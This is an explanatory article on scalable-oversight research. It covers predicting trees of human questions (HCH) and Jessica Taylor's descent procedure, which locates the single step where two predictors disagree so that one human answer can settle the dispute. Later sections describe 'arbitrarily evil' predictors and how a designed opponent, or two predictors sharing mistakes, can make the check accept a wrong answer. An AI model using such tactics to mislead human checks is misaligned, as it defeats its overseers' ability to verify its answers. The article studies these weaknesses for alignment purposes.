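# Finding the step where two predictors of a human question tree disagree

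## Predicting a tree of human questions

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised way of answering hard questions. It comes from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they could also consult the machine. This produces a tree of questions, each answered by a copy of the same person. Nobody could run such a tree at full size, so researchers have asked whether an AI system could predict its answers instead. When two of these systems predict different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, but a real human only has time to check a tiny part of the tree to find out which.

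### The tree and its parts

The definition comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted on 29 January 2016. He calls the human Hugh.

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether he and his wife should drive to a wedding or take the train, based only on cost. Hugh asks the machine what driving will cost and what the train will cost. One copy of Hugh takes the train question, looks up two return tickets at £48 each and answers £96. Another copy takes the driving question and splits it into the amount of fuel, the price of fuel and the price of parking. Three more copies answer 30 litres, £1.50 a litre and £20. The copy that asked them multiplies the amount of fuel by its price, adds the parking and answers £65. Hugh compares £65 with £96 and says they should drive.

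That question tree has six nodes. A node is one question as one copy of Hugh receives it, and the top node is the root. At each node, Hugh takes a local step, in which he answers directly, asks particular sub-questions, or combines the answers that come back.

The scheme is appealing because no single step in the example is hard. Christiano thought HCH was the best way then available to define a human's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he added that it had plenty of problems. People disagree about whether enough small steps add up to a wise answer to a hard question, but that dispute is separate from whether a prediction of the tree is accurate, since a perfectly accurate prediction can still be foolish if Hugh is foolish.

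Commenters on Christiano's post asked how the process ever stops. Richard Kennaway pointed out that if the real Hugh responds to a question by consulting the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same, and so must the copy's copy. Vaniver replied that this depends on Hugh's habits. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody does any work, but if he answers whatever he can and divides only what is too complicated, the questions shrink and the tree should end. Christiano conceded to a third commenter that where the chains of questions never end, specifying the human does not determine HCH, because more than one set of answers fits the definition, and some of them may be bad. A search that moves down the tree therefore requires the chains of questions to end.

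### Why predict it

The most obvious reason is the tree's size. Under the same post, a commenter, cousin_it, asked what ten levels of people could do if each person thought for one day and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Ten such levels contain about 1.1 billion nodes. At one day per node, that is about three million years of Hugh's time (this calculation is not Christiano's).

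There are also no copies of Hugh. Rafael Harth later commented that the definition requires time to stop for each human while the part of the tree below him finishes its work. People who want to try the scheme with real workers have to compromise. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up human thinking, describes three ways to do so. The organisers can stop the worker's clock while the sub-questions are out, which in effect gives the worker extra time to think. They can also pass the job to a new worker after each sub-question, but this loses any thoughts the first worker didn't write in the notes. Or they can make the worker write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, in which case no human thinks about them once they arrive.

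A predictor avoids all this by never running the tree. To settle disagreements, we must be able to query it at any node for both the answer and the local step Hugh would take there. In the wedding example, we could ask for the cost of driving and get "£65", or ask what Hugh does with the driving question and get "he asks about fuel, fuel price and parking".

Christiano distinguished two targets. One is the ideal tree itself. The other, which he wrote as HCHᴾ for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Because the human consults the predictor rather than another perfect copy, a real person can use it and write an answer that serves as training data. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well than a direct prediction of the ideal tree, but to be easier to build. The writer of a later forum post, *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, was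 more pessimistic about predicting the ideal tree directly. He had "basically given up" on using the advice of untrusted experts to predict large computations made of many calls to a human, because such an expert can distort how the human's answers to different questions relate to each other, and short experiments would hardly detect the distortion. With either target, a person can supply the truth about one local step at a time, but never about the whole tree.

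### One human answer a day

Christiano worked on the shortage of human answers before he posted the definition of HCH. He brought the problem to the forum on 3 January 2016. His full statement of it is *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, which he wrote for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. In active learning, the learner or its trainer chooses which examples a human should label.

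In Christiano's version, a predictor answers 100,000 questions every day, and a real human has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one of the predictions is not acceptably good. The task is to choose which question the human answers each day so that there are as few bad days as possible.

One human answer a day is very few. *Automated assistants*, which describes a helper built on a predictor, has the user supply training data for perhaps 1% of commands. At that rate, 100,000 questions a day would require 1,000 human answers. If the daily question is instead picked at random, and one prediction in each day's batch is bad, the check would find a bad one about once every 100,000 days, or roughly every 270 years.

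Christiano supposes that some prediction algorithm, which he calls GoodEnough, makes acceptably good predictions, and that the available predictor does almost as well over any sequence of data points. He measures this in log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the human's actual answer loses −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one quarter means a loss of 2 bits. The predictor's total loss exceeds GoodEnough's by at most 10 bits, so the probability it gave to the whole record of human answers is at least 1/1024 of the probability GoodEnough gave. If its expected loss over a day is within one bit of GoodEnough's, its predictions that day are acceptable.

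A mistake counts against the 10-bit allowance only if the human answers the question, in which case the predictor also learns from it. The predictor can therefore repeat a mistake on an unchecked question day after day. Christiano asks for a method that works even when the errors are adversarial, meaning that they occur wherever they do the most damage.

Christiano's predictor is opaque. If it instead kept a readable list of weighted hypotheses about Hugh, one could find the question on which they disagreed most and ask him that question. The important measure is the gap between the predictor and GoodEnough, but Christiano saw no clear way to estimate it from outside. A large loss on a question isn't a reliable sign of a fault, because Hugh's answer may have been hard to predict. Guaranteeing a limit on the number of bad days over repeated use is a separate mathematical problem.

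### An error deep in the tree

Christiano then poses a harder, "tree-structured" version, in which each day brings a separate prediction problem for every string of up to 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 of these, counting the empty string, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Almost none will come up on a given day, but he assumes that a day can go badly merely because the predictor would answer one of them badly if it did come up.

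His example is a user who asks how many 100-bit prime numbers there are. The question at each string s is how many of those primes begin with the bits s. A human who gets the question for the string 10 can ask for the counts at 100 and 101 and add them. Suppose the predictor outputs an absurdly large number for the string 100100. The human one level up adds that number to a sensible one and passes on the inflated sum. Each human above does the same, so the total at the root is far too high.

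A version with four-bit numbers, which is not Christiano's, is small enough to check by hand. The four-bit numbers run from 8 to 15, and two of them, 11 and 13, are prime. In this example, the predictor is wrong only at the node for the leading bits 100, where it counts both 8 and 9 as primes.

| Leading bits | Numbers covered | True count | Count with the error at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all of them) | 8 to 15 | 2 | 4 |
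| 10 | 8 to 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 12 to 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 and 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 101 | 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 12 and 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 14 and 15 | 0 | 0 |

Every addition in the last column is correct, yet the root answer is double the true one. The human at node 10 correctly handles the 2 and the 1 he receives, and the human above him also works correctly, so watching either of them would not reveal the error.

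Christiano adds the condition that the predictor must be able to predict its own bad answer at the deep node. Its answer at the root is a forecast of what a human would say after seeing the answers from below. If it predicts the bad number, it also predicts the bad total that follows, so the error reaches the root because the predictor is accurate about everything else. If it does not predict the bad number, its root answer may be right even though its answers lower down don't add up to it. Some errors also have no effect at the root. In the wedding tree, a fuel price of £3.00 raises the cost of driving to £110 and sends the couple to the station, but a price of £1.60 leaves the advice unchanged.

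Christiano thought the tree version was much harder to solve well than the plain one, and harder even to formalise. He wrote that if it proved impossible, that would be a real challenge to the whole plan of building a capable system from predictions of a human who consults predictions.

### The exchange on the forum

Six weeks later, on 17 February 2016, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, took up the problem on the forum under the name jessicata. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* (Taylor, 2016) replaced the single opaque predictor with n predictors of a human's answers. One is good, the others may be "arbitrarily evil", and nobody knows which one is good.

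With several predictors, an outside observer can at least see where their outputs differ. Christiano's approach, as Taylor described it, was to search for questions on which the predictors disagree, ask the human those questions, and drop the predictors that turn out wrong. Taylor kept the principle but restricted the search, because a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a question that does harm when a human reads it. Her system takes questions in the order they arrive. It outputs the common answer when the predictors with good records agree. If they differ significantly, it asks the human, outputs the human's answer, and scores each predictor on how well it did.

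Christiano objected in the comments that this did not fit the schemes he had been considering. He wrote that a system of that kind depends implicitly on its answers to a very large number of questions, and he pointed to the tree-structured case. The prime-counting example shows the problem. Only the root question comes from a user. If the predictors disagree about it, the system asks the human, who cannot count 100-bit primes unaided. His local step is to ask for two smaller counts, and the predictors may disagree about those as well. The original mistake may be a hundred levels further down, among some 10³⁰ questions.

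Taylor replied that if a question is unsafe to put to a real human, most ways of asking it inside the tree are unsafe too, so it was unclear why anyone would want a tree that contained it. As for the tree's size, she argued that if a sample of its questions is safe to ask, a "simple recursive algorithm" will find where the predictors disagree, whenever the disagreement reaches the root. The algorithm starts at the root and keeps following a difference between the predictors downward. In an edit, she also told Christiano that his original proposal would work fine for 100,000 questions; she had been picturing an astronomically larger number when she criticised it.

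Christiano agreed and withdrew the complaint. He now thought the hierarchy made the problem more subtle but did not rule out Taylor's approach. He still would have liked to make up troublesome questions in advance instead of waiting for them to arrive, which her technique did not quite allow. He suggested that one might force the invented questions to look much like real ones, but he called the situation tricky.

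Taylor did not name her algorithm, which we will call "the descent." It is appealing because the human has little to do. In the prime tree, at most a hundred splits separate the root from any question at the bottom, so the descent can follow a disagreement about the total through only a limited number of levels before it reaches a single local step, which a real person can perform. This helps only if one of the two is a good predictor, meaning that it is right about the answers and the local steps at every node the descent could reach. Even then, the human checks only one step and nobody looks at the other 10³⁰ or so nodes, which raises the question of what the check shows about the answer at the root.

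## How the procedure finds the disputed step

Taylor's comment sketches the descent and suggests a setup in which Hugh either answers a question X or returns a pair of questions, Y and Z. If he returns the pair, a second copy of Hugh answers Y. A third copy receives Z with the answer to Y written after it, and his answer becomes the answer to X.

In the wedding example, X asks whether to drive or take the train. Hugh could return "What will driving cost?" as Y and "Should we drive or take the train, if driving costs the following amount?" as Z. The copy of Hugh who receives Z sees "£65" appended to it. He still doesn't know the train fare, so he returns his own pair of questions. The next copy sees that driving costs £65 and the train costs £96, and answers that they should drive.

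Each copy knows only what his question tells him, so Z must include everything that matters from earlier steps. The advantage is that Hugh can choose his next question after seeing the previous answer. Combining the answers also needs no special rule, because the last copy in the chain combines them when he answers directly.

### The algorithm

Call the predictors A and B, and write A(X) for A's answer to the question X. The descent then runs as follows.

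```
X = the root question
if A(X) = B(X): stop, because there is no dispute to follow
repeat:
    if A and B predict different local steps at X:
        ask the human X, and stop
    if the step they both predict is a pair (Y, Z):
        if A(Y) ≠ B(Y): set X = Y, and repeat
        W = Z followed by the answer that both give to Y
        if A(W) ≠ B(W): set X = W, and repeat
    stop, because A or B is not self-consistent
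```

Taylor spelled out the comparisons as far as Y and ended with "and so on", so the lines about W and the final line fill in what she left implicit. The descent has to check the local step first because, if A expects Hugh to ask about fuel and B expects him to ask about train fares, there is no common sub-question on which to compare them.

### Why it ends at a disputed step

The proof, which is not in Taylor's comment, assumes that the tree is finite and that both predictors are self-consistent. If a self-consistent predictor predicts that Hugh will answer X directly, it gives the predicted answer to X. If it predicts that he will return the pair (Y, Z), its answer to X equals its answer to the question formed by Z followed by its answer to Y.

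A and B give different answers at every node the descent visits. This invariant holds at the root, since otherwise the descent would not start. Suppose it holds at X, and A and B predict the same local step there. That step cannot be a direct answer. If both predicted that Hugh would answer "6", each predictor's answer at X would also be 6 by self-consistency, but their answers at X differ.

The step must therefore be a pair (Y, Z). If A and B differ on Y, the descent moves to Y, where the invariant holds. If they agree on Y, both continue to the same question W. By self-consistency, A(X) = A(W) and B(X) = B(W). Since A(X) and B(X) differ, so do A(W) and B(W). The descent then moves to W, where the invariant also holds.

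Each move goes one level down a finite tree, so the descent must eventually stop. It can only stop at a node where the predictors disagree about the local step.

If A or B is a good predictor, the descent ends as long as Hugh's real tree is finite. The descent moves only when both predictors expect the same step, and the good predictor is right about that step, so the descent never leaves the real tree. If the other predictor invents a question, the two disagree at that step and the descent stops there. Ought describes a version that keeps the real tree finite by setting a global limit of n on the sub-calls that the copies of the human can make. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on n.

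### Counting the primes from 0 to 15

The four-bit prime tree shows the whole search if extended to cover every number from 0 (0000) to 15 (1111). Six of these are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Hugh again adds the counts for the two halves of each range, and when only one number is left, he decides whether it is prime. This tree has 31 nodes.

Here Hugh asks his two sub-questions together, which changes the algorithm slightly. The procedure compares the predictors' answers for each half and moves to a half where they differ. If the predictors agree on both halves, they can only disagree about the addition, so Hugh receives the two agreed counts and adds them.

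Predictor A correctly answers 6. Predictor B answers 7, because it takes 15 for a prime.

| Leading bits | Numbers covered | A's count | B's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the root) | 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | the descent starts |
| 0 | 0 to 7 | 4 | 4 | no dispute |
| 1 | 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | the descent moves here |
| 10 | 8 to 11 | 1 | 1 | no dispute |
| 11 | 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | the descent moves here |
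| 110 | 12 and 13 | 1 | 1 | no dispute |
| 111 | 14 and 15 | 0 | 1 | the descent moves here |
| 1110 | 14 | 0 | 0 | no dispute |
| 1111 | 15 | 0 | 1 | the descent moves here and stops |

At node 1111, A predicts that Hugh will answer 0 and B predicts that he will answer 1. The real Hugh notices that 15 is 3 times 5 and answers 0. The search has compared the predictors at nine of the 31 nodes and used one human answer.

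If B made two mistakes, the descent could miss one or both of them. If B counted both 9 and 15 as primes, its total would be 8, and at the node for leading bit 1 it would disagree with A about both halves. A descent that follows the first difference it meets would end at 9, and Hugh would never see the question about 15. If B instead counted 15 as a prime but left out 2, its total would be 6, the same as A's, so the descent would not start.

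B could also be right about which individual numbers are prime but wrong about the addition. Suppose both predictors count one prime in 8 to 11 and one in 12 to 15, but B expects Hugh to add 1 and 1 and get 3. B then answers 3 for leading bit 1 and 7 at the root. B is still self-consistent because its answers match the incorrect sum it expects from Hugh. The descent compares the predictors' answers at the root, 0, 1, 10 and 11, and stops at node 1 because they agree on both of its halves. Hugh then has to say how many primes begin with 1 if each half contains one, without checking those two counts.

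In Taylor's form, Hugh asks about one half at a time. At the root, Y is "How many primes have the leading bit 0?" and Z is "How many primes are there from 0 to 15, if the count for leading bit 0 is the following?" Both predictors answer 4 to Y, so the descent moves to Z with that 4 appended. The copy of Hugh who receives this text returns a new Y and Z. The new Y is for the count with leading bit 1. A answers 2 and B answers 3, so the descent moves to that Y. If they had agreed, the next copy would have read both counts and added them.

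Each node where Hugh splits the range therefore becomes three nodes, one for each half he asks about and one for the addition. The tree grows from 31 nodes to 61, and the route from the root to 1111 takes eight moves instead of four. A disputed addition now has its own node, where Hugh answers directly.

### What the search costs

Comparing two answers takes two predictor calls, one to A and one to B, and so does comparing two local steps. Suppose Hugh asks at most b sub-questions at each node, all at once, and no node is more than d moves below the root. The descent compares answers once at the root and at most b times per move, for at most 1 + bd answer comparisons. It also compares local steps at no more than d + 1 nodes. The whole procedure therefore takes at most 2(b + 1)d + 4 predictor calls. It always needs exactly one human answer.

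| Tree | d | b | Nodes | Predictor calls, at most | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes from 0 to 15 | 4 | 2 | 31 | 28 | 1 |
| Ten levels of people, ten questions each | 9 | 10 | about 1.1 billion | 202 | 1 |
| Primes with 100 bits | 100 | 2 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 604 | 1 |

Taylor's form takes somewhat more calls. A node with b sub-questions turns into a chain, so the depth can grow to bd, and each move can take three comparisons. The limit becomes 6bd + 4 calls, which is less than three times as many. The prime example takes 44 calls.

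The human does so little of the work because each predictor's answers are checked against the other's. Algorithmic debugging, a technique for finding faults in programs, searches a similar tree but has a programmer judge each intermediate result. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, used 28 programs to measure how many questions the programmer has to answer under different search orders. When the debugger searched from the top down, as the descent does, it asked the programmer about 21% of the nodes on average. The shape of the tree mattered more than its size. One program with 4,619 nodes needed about 21 questions on average, while another with 228 nodes needed about 65.

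A single answer may still take a human a lot of work. *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis*, a 2023 paper on this kind of debugging, argues that the number of questions alone is not a realistic measure of efficiency. In the descent, the disputed step could come after a chain of fifty others, and Hugh would then have to read all fifty answers before he could reply.

### Long chains of questions

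The savings come from trees that are wide and shallow. They disappear if Hugh works through a long task one item at a time.

Suppose Hugh counts the primes up to a million by checking each number in turn. At each node, Y is the question of whether the next number is prime, and Z is the instruction to the next copy to continue from the total so far. The tree is then a chain about a million links long, with one small question attached to each link. If the predictors disagree only about a number near the end, the descent has to pass nearly every link, which takes about six million predictor calls. If Hugh had split the range in half each time, the tree would have been 20 levels deep and the descent would have needed at most 124 calls.

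The descent cannot jump to the middle of the chain, because the text of the question there includes the total so far, which depends on all the earlier answers. Asking for answers along the chain would not help either, because every Z question in it has the same answer as the root, so A and B disagree at each one they both reach.

The procedure can halve the chain if the predictors can also give the text of the question at any position. Both would first give the text at position 500,000. If the texts match, the disputed step comes later, because A and B still give different answers to the same question. If the texts differ, the disputed step comes earlier. About 20 rounds, or 40 predictor calls, would leave two neighbouring positions, with matching texts at the first and different texts at the second. A and B must then disagree about Hugh's local step at the first position or about the answer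 to its Y. Programmers use the same kind of halving to search long computations.

This works because Z carries forward everything the next copy will know, so if the texts match, the situations do too. Self-consistency now also requires that a predictor's text for each position follow from its text for the previous position, together with the local step and the answer to Y that it predicts there. Otherwise the halving could end between two positions where A and B have nothing to disagree about.

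### When two answers count as different

It is obvious whether A(X) and B(X) are equal when they are numbers, but often not when they are ordinary sentences. For example, one predictor may predict that Hugh will ask "How much fuel will we need?" and the other that he will ask "How many litres of petrol does the drive take?"

The simplest rule counts any difference in wording as a disagreement. The proof would still work, but a good predictor would have to forecast Hugh's exact words, which is far more than anyone needs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting with language models, gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", and notes that matching by rules produces false matches as well as false differences.

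The procedure can fail if it misjudges whether two answers are the same. If it treats two versions of the same answer as different, it moves into a part of the tree where A and B agree in substance, and Hugh may end up answering a question that both predicted correctly. If it treats two different answers as the same, it misses the real dispute. At the root, this prevents the search from starting. Further down, it can lead the procedure to place the error in how Hugh combines his sub-answers when the error is in one of the sub-answers.

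A looser rule must meet two conditions for the proof to hold. First, it must be transitive, meaning that if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. The proof uses transitivity each time it carries a match at a lower node back up to X. A rule such as "within £5" is not transitive, since £60 matches £64 and £64 matches £68, but £60 does not match £68. Second, Hugh must respond the same way to answers that match.

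Researchers who measure how much a language model's answers vary have proposed definitions of equivalence that could be used here. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models*, a 2025 paper, treats two texts as equivalent if one is true exactly when the other is, and proves that this relation is transitive. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, a 2026 paper, requires each answer to imply the other in the context of the question. Under that rule, "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" match when the question asks for a name.

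The context has to include what Hugh will do next. Suppose Y asks whether the car or the train is cheaper, A answers "the car", and B answers "the car, by £31". The difference doesn't matter if Hugh only wants the cheaper option, but it does if he would pay £40 extra to avoid driving. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* models the human as a function that takes a string of text, so these two answers lead to different next questions.

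The descent can test whether the difference matters by putting A's wording after Z and asking both predictors for an answer. If they disagree, the search can continue from there, because both are now responding to the same text. If they agree, B's answer must have changed with the wording, since B disagreed with A at X. The £31 therefore affects what B expects Hugh to do, and the descent should go to Y after all. Taylor's procedure doesn't include this test, but adding it takes no extra calls, because the algorithm already compares the predictors at W.

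Software for comparing meaning still makes many errors. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general-purpose text encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for comparison, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another made the opposite mistake, giving an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. The researchers then trained an encoder that takes the question and answer together as input. It improved results in 120 of 126 tests on a related task, detecting unreliable answers.

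A language model can also compare the answers. *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of reasoning over very large document collections, prompts a model to decide whether two answers are equivalent "without attempting to solve the original problem". The descent needs the same restriction because the questions near the root are too hard for anyone to solve directly.

How well this works depends on the material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model and human judges agreed on whether answers were correct 88.3% of the time. The model rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%, so nearly all its mistakes would be false differences in the descent. Agreement was lower in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), where models scored how closely the answers in sets of five agreed in meaning. They gave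 exactly the same score as the human experts 66% of the time.

The descent makes many comparisons, so small error rates add up. If each comparison were right 88.3% of the time and the errors were independent, all nine answer comparisons in the prime example would be right only about one time in three. The 100-bit tree can need 201 answer comparisons. To get all of them right 99% of the time, the comparison method could make only about one mistake in 20,000 comparisons.

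Language models may not be transitive judges either. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a kind of inconsistency in which a model rates responses 1 and 2 as equal, and 2 and 3 as equal, but not 1 and 3. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measured how often four models violated transitivity when judging summaries, and found overall rates between 0.8% and 4.1%. But the violations were spread widely, and when one model judged fluency, two thirds of the documents had at least one. Both papers studied judgments of the quality of texts, not of whether they mean the same thing, so these rates may not apply to the descent.

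The most reliable remedy is to limit what Hugh can write. If he must answer with a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and must fill in a template when he asks a sub-question, a simple program can make every comparison. The prime tree already works this way. However, some questions don't fit a template, and Hugh may have to leave out a qualification that the next copy needs.

Free text is easier to handle at the disputed step, because Hugh's own answer is available there as a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that language models are very good at matching free-form answers to a reference answer, and significantly more accurate than models that judge answers without one. Earlier comparisons in the descent have only the two predictors' answers, with no reference to check them against.

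## What one human answer proves

Taylor stopped once the descent had found a step where the predictors disagree. She did not work out what the human's answer there proves, so the proof and the examples with Hugh below are not hers.

### The result for one good predictor

Assume that both predictors are self-consistent, that Hugh's tree is finite, and that Hugh always responds to the same text in the same way, whether he is real or a copy inside the tree. Real people's answers vary, but we ignore this for now. Suppose A and B give different root answers and one of the two predictors is good. Then Hugh's answer at the disputed step rules out the other predictor, and the one that remains has the right root answer.

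The descent stops at a node X, where A and B predict different local steps. Hugh takes a single step at X. His step can match at most one of the two predictions, so at least one predictor is wrong about X.

Suppose A is the good predictor. The descent has reached X, so A is right about Hugh's step there. B predicted a different step, so the procedure removes B. The descent began at the root, so A is also right about the root answer.

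Self-consistency only ensures that the descent ends at a disputed step. A good predictor is automatically self-consistent, because the true answers in the tree follow from Hugh's true steps. In practice, we therefore need to assume self-consistency only for the other predictor.

The right answer is still only the one the tree of Hughs would give. If Hugh believed that 9 was prime, a good predictor would count seven primes from 0 to 15.

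If we know that exactly one of two predictors, A and B, is good, Hugh's answer always identifies it, whereas a coin toss would pick it half the time. Hugh supplies one bit of information, the choice between A and B. The good predictor supplies all 28 digits of the number of 100-bit primes.

### When neither predictor is good

Hugh's answer shows that at least one predictor made a mistake, whether or not either predictor is good. What we can conclude about the root depends entirely on the predictor that his answer doesn't show to be wrong.

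| The two predictors | What happens | What the accepted root answer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is good, and they agree at the root | Nobody asks Hugh anything | It is right |
| One is good, and they differ at the root | Hugh's answer removes the other | It is right |
| Neither is good, and they differ at the root | Hugh's answer removes one or both | If one survives, its answer may be right or wrong |
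| Neither is good, and they agree at the root | Nobody asks Hugh anything | It may be right or wrong |

An outside observer cannot tell the first row from the last, and usually cannot tell the second from the third. The procedure chooses between two predictors but does not prove that the chosen predictor's answer is right. If there is a 90% chance that at least one predictor is good, the accepted answer is right at least 90% of the time, with no guarantee in the other 10% of cases. Hugh cannot raise the 90% by answering more carefully.

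If the disputed step is a yes-or-no question, such as whether 15 is prime, Hugh's answer must match exactly one predictor's, even if both predictors are bad. If he can answer freely, he may contradict both, and only that outcome proves that neither predictor was good.

Two bad predictors can also lead the descent out of Hugh's real tree. In Taylor's form, the second question at the root includes the count for 0 to 7. If both predictors wrongly make that count 5, the next question has a 5 where the real tree has a 4. Hugh can still answer it, and one predictor may be wrong about his answer, but no copy of Hugh in the real tree would read that question.

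### The predictor with the right answer can lose

The prime tree shows why we cannot replace "good" with the weaker condition that one of the two predictors has the right answer at the root.

Predictor P correctly predicts 6 primes from 0 to 15, but only because it makes two mistakes that cancel, counting 1 as a prime and leaving out 13. Predictor Q classifies both of those numbers correctly but counts 15 as a prime, so it predicts 7. Both predictors are self-consistent. The descent compares their answers for the lower half of each range first and moves down as soon as it finds a difference.

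| Leading bits | Numbers covered | P's count | Q's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the root) | 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | the descent starts |
| 0 | 0 to 7 | 5 | 4 | the descent moves here |
| 00 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 | the descent moves here |
| 000 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | the descent moves here |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no dispute |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the descent moves here and stops |

Hugh says that 1 is not prime. P predicted that he would say it was, so the procedure removes P and accepts Q's answer of 7. Hugh answered correctly, and the search worked correctly. P was wrong about the step, but that error did not cause the difference of one between P and Q at the root, because another of P's errors cancelled it out.

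Even with the same predictors and the same human, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. If the descent checks the upper half of each range first, it goes from 8 to 15, to 12 to 15, to 14 and 15, and stops at 15. Hugh says that 15 is not prime, so the procedure rejects Q and accepts P's correct answer, 6. When one predictor is good, the order makes no difference, because the good predictor wins wherever the descent stops.

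A more thorough search would follow every disagreement to the bottom of the tree. P and Q disagree about three numbers, 1, 13 and 15, and Hugh would find P wrong about two of them and Q wrong about one. His three answers, together with the thirteen on which P and Q agree, would give the right total. This works here because P and Q make no mistakes in common. The search requires one human answer for every disputed number, and in the 100-bit tree two predictors could disagree about an astronomical number of entries.

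### Which steps a good predictor must get right

In any one run, Hugh tests each predictor on a single step. A predictor still needs to be right about more than a few nodes, because its opponent's answers determine where the descent goes.

If a predictor A is right everywhere, then for any node v in the prime tree we can build a self-consistent opponent that predicts a wrong local step at v, and therefore a wrong count. Above v, the opponent adds up the counts correctly, so its totals are wrong all the way to the root. It matches A at every other node, so the descent goes straight to v, where we ask Hugh about the local step. Since v could be any node, A must be right about all 31 of them.

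The same construction works in any tree for any node whose answer can change the root answer, though some nodes also need a change elsewhere. If two roads are open and Hugh will drive as long as either one is, falsely reporting the first as closed doesn't change his decision. An opponent that reports both as closed does change it, and the resulting dispute leads to the node about the first road. The only nodes the construction can't reach are those Hugh ignores whatever their answers are.

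A predictor must also be right on questions where its mistakes don't change its final advice. Suppose that in the wedding example a predictor is right about everything except the price of fuel, which it puts at £1.60 a litre instead of £1.50. This makes the cost of driving £68 instead of £65, but its advice to drive is still correct. An opponent has the right fuel price but wrongly puts a return train ticket at £30. Its totals are £65 for driving and £60 for the train, so it advises the couple to take the train.

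The descent first compares the two driving costs, £68 and £65. Because they differ, it moves down to the price of fuel, where Hugh finds that petrol costs £1.50. The procedure removes the predictor that was 10p out and accepts the advice to take the train, although nobody has checked the £30 ticket price.

The definition of a good predictor therefore covers every node the descent could reach, which is a very strong requirement for a large tree. A predictor that was wrong about one local step in a billion would be wrong about some 2.5 × 10²¹ steps in the 100-bit prime tree. Someone who knew of one of these mistakes could design an opponent that wins by being right at that step and wrong at another. If someone fixes the opponent's answers without knowing where the mistakes are, an imperfect predictor has a better chance, because it only needs to be right about the one step that Hugh performs.

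A similar problem arises when a person questions a single model. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the person accepts the model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The model's answers can influence which questions come next, so this limit has to hold after every possible conversation history.

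### Checking a step at random

An alternative is to ignore the disagreement and check one local step at random. Someone picks a node, shows Hugh its question and the predictor's answers to any sub-questions, and compares what he does with the prediction. If the predictor is wrong about exactly one of N local steps, this check finds the mistake with probability 1/N.

| Tree | Local steps (N) | Chance that one random check finds the error | Random checks for an even chance |
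|---|---|---|---|
| Primes from 0 to 15 | 31 | about 3% | 16 |
| Ten levels of people, ten questions each | about 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 556 million |
| Primes with 100 bits | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For the tree with ten levels of people, checking one answer a day would take about 1.5 million years to reach an even chance of finding the error. The descent finds the error with a single human answer if the error changes the root answer and the other predictor is good.

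Random checking needs no second predictor, can estimate how common mistakes are, and can catch a mistake that two predictors share, which the descent would miss. If 300 random checks turn up no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the predictor is wrong about fewer than 1% of its local steps. But this is weak evidence that the final answer at the root is right, because 1% of the ten-level tree is 11 million steps, and a single wrong step can be enough to make that answer wrong.

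### Mistakes that both predictors make

Suppose A and B both count 9 as a prime, and B also counts 15. A answers 7 and B answers 8. Both answer 2 at the node for 8 to 11, so the descent continues to 15, where they disagree. Hugh says that 15 is not prime, and the procedure removes B and accepts A's wrong answer of 7. If B had been right about 15, both predictors would have answered 7 at the root and the procedure would not have asked Hugh anything.

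This does not contradict the result for one good predictor, because a good predictor has no mistakes to share. But if neither predictor is good, it matters a lot whether they make the same mistakes, because different mistakes make them disagree, which at least starts a search. Language models are the obvious candidates for predictors today, and several groups have measured how often different models make the same mistake.

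Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, of 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

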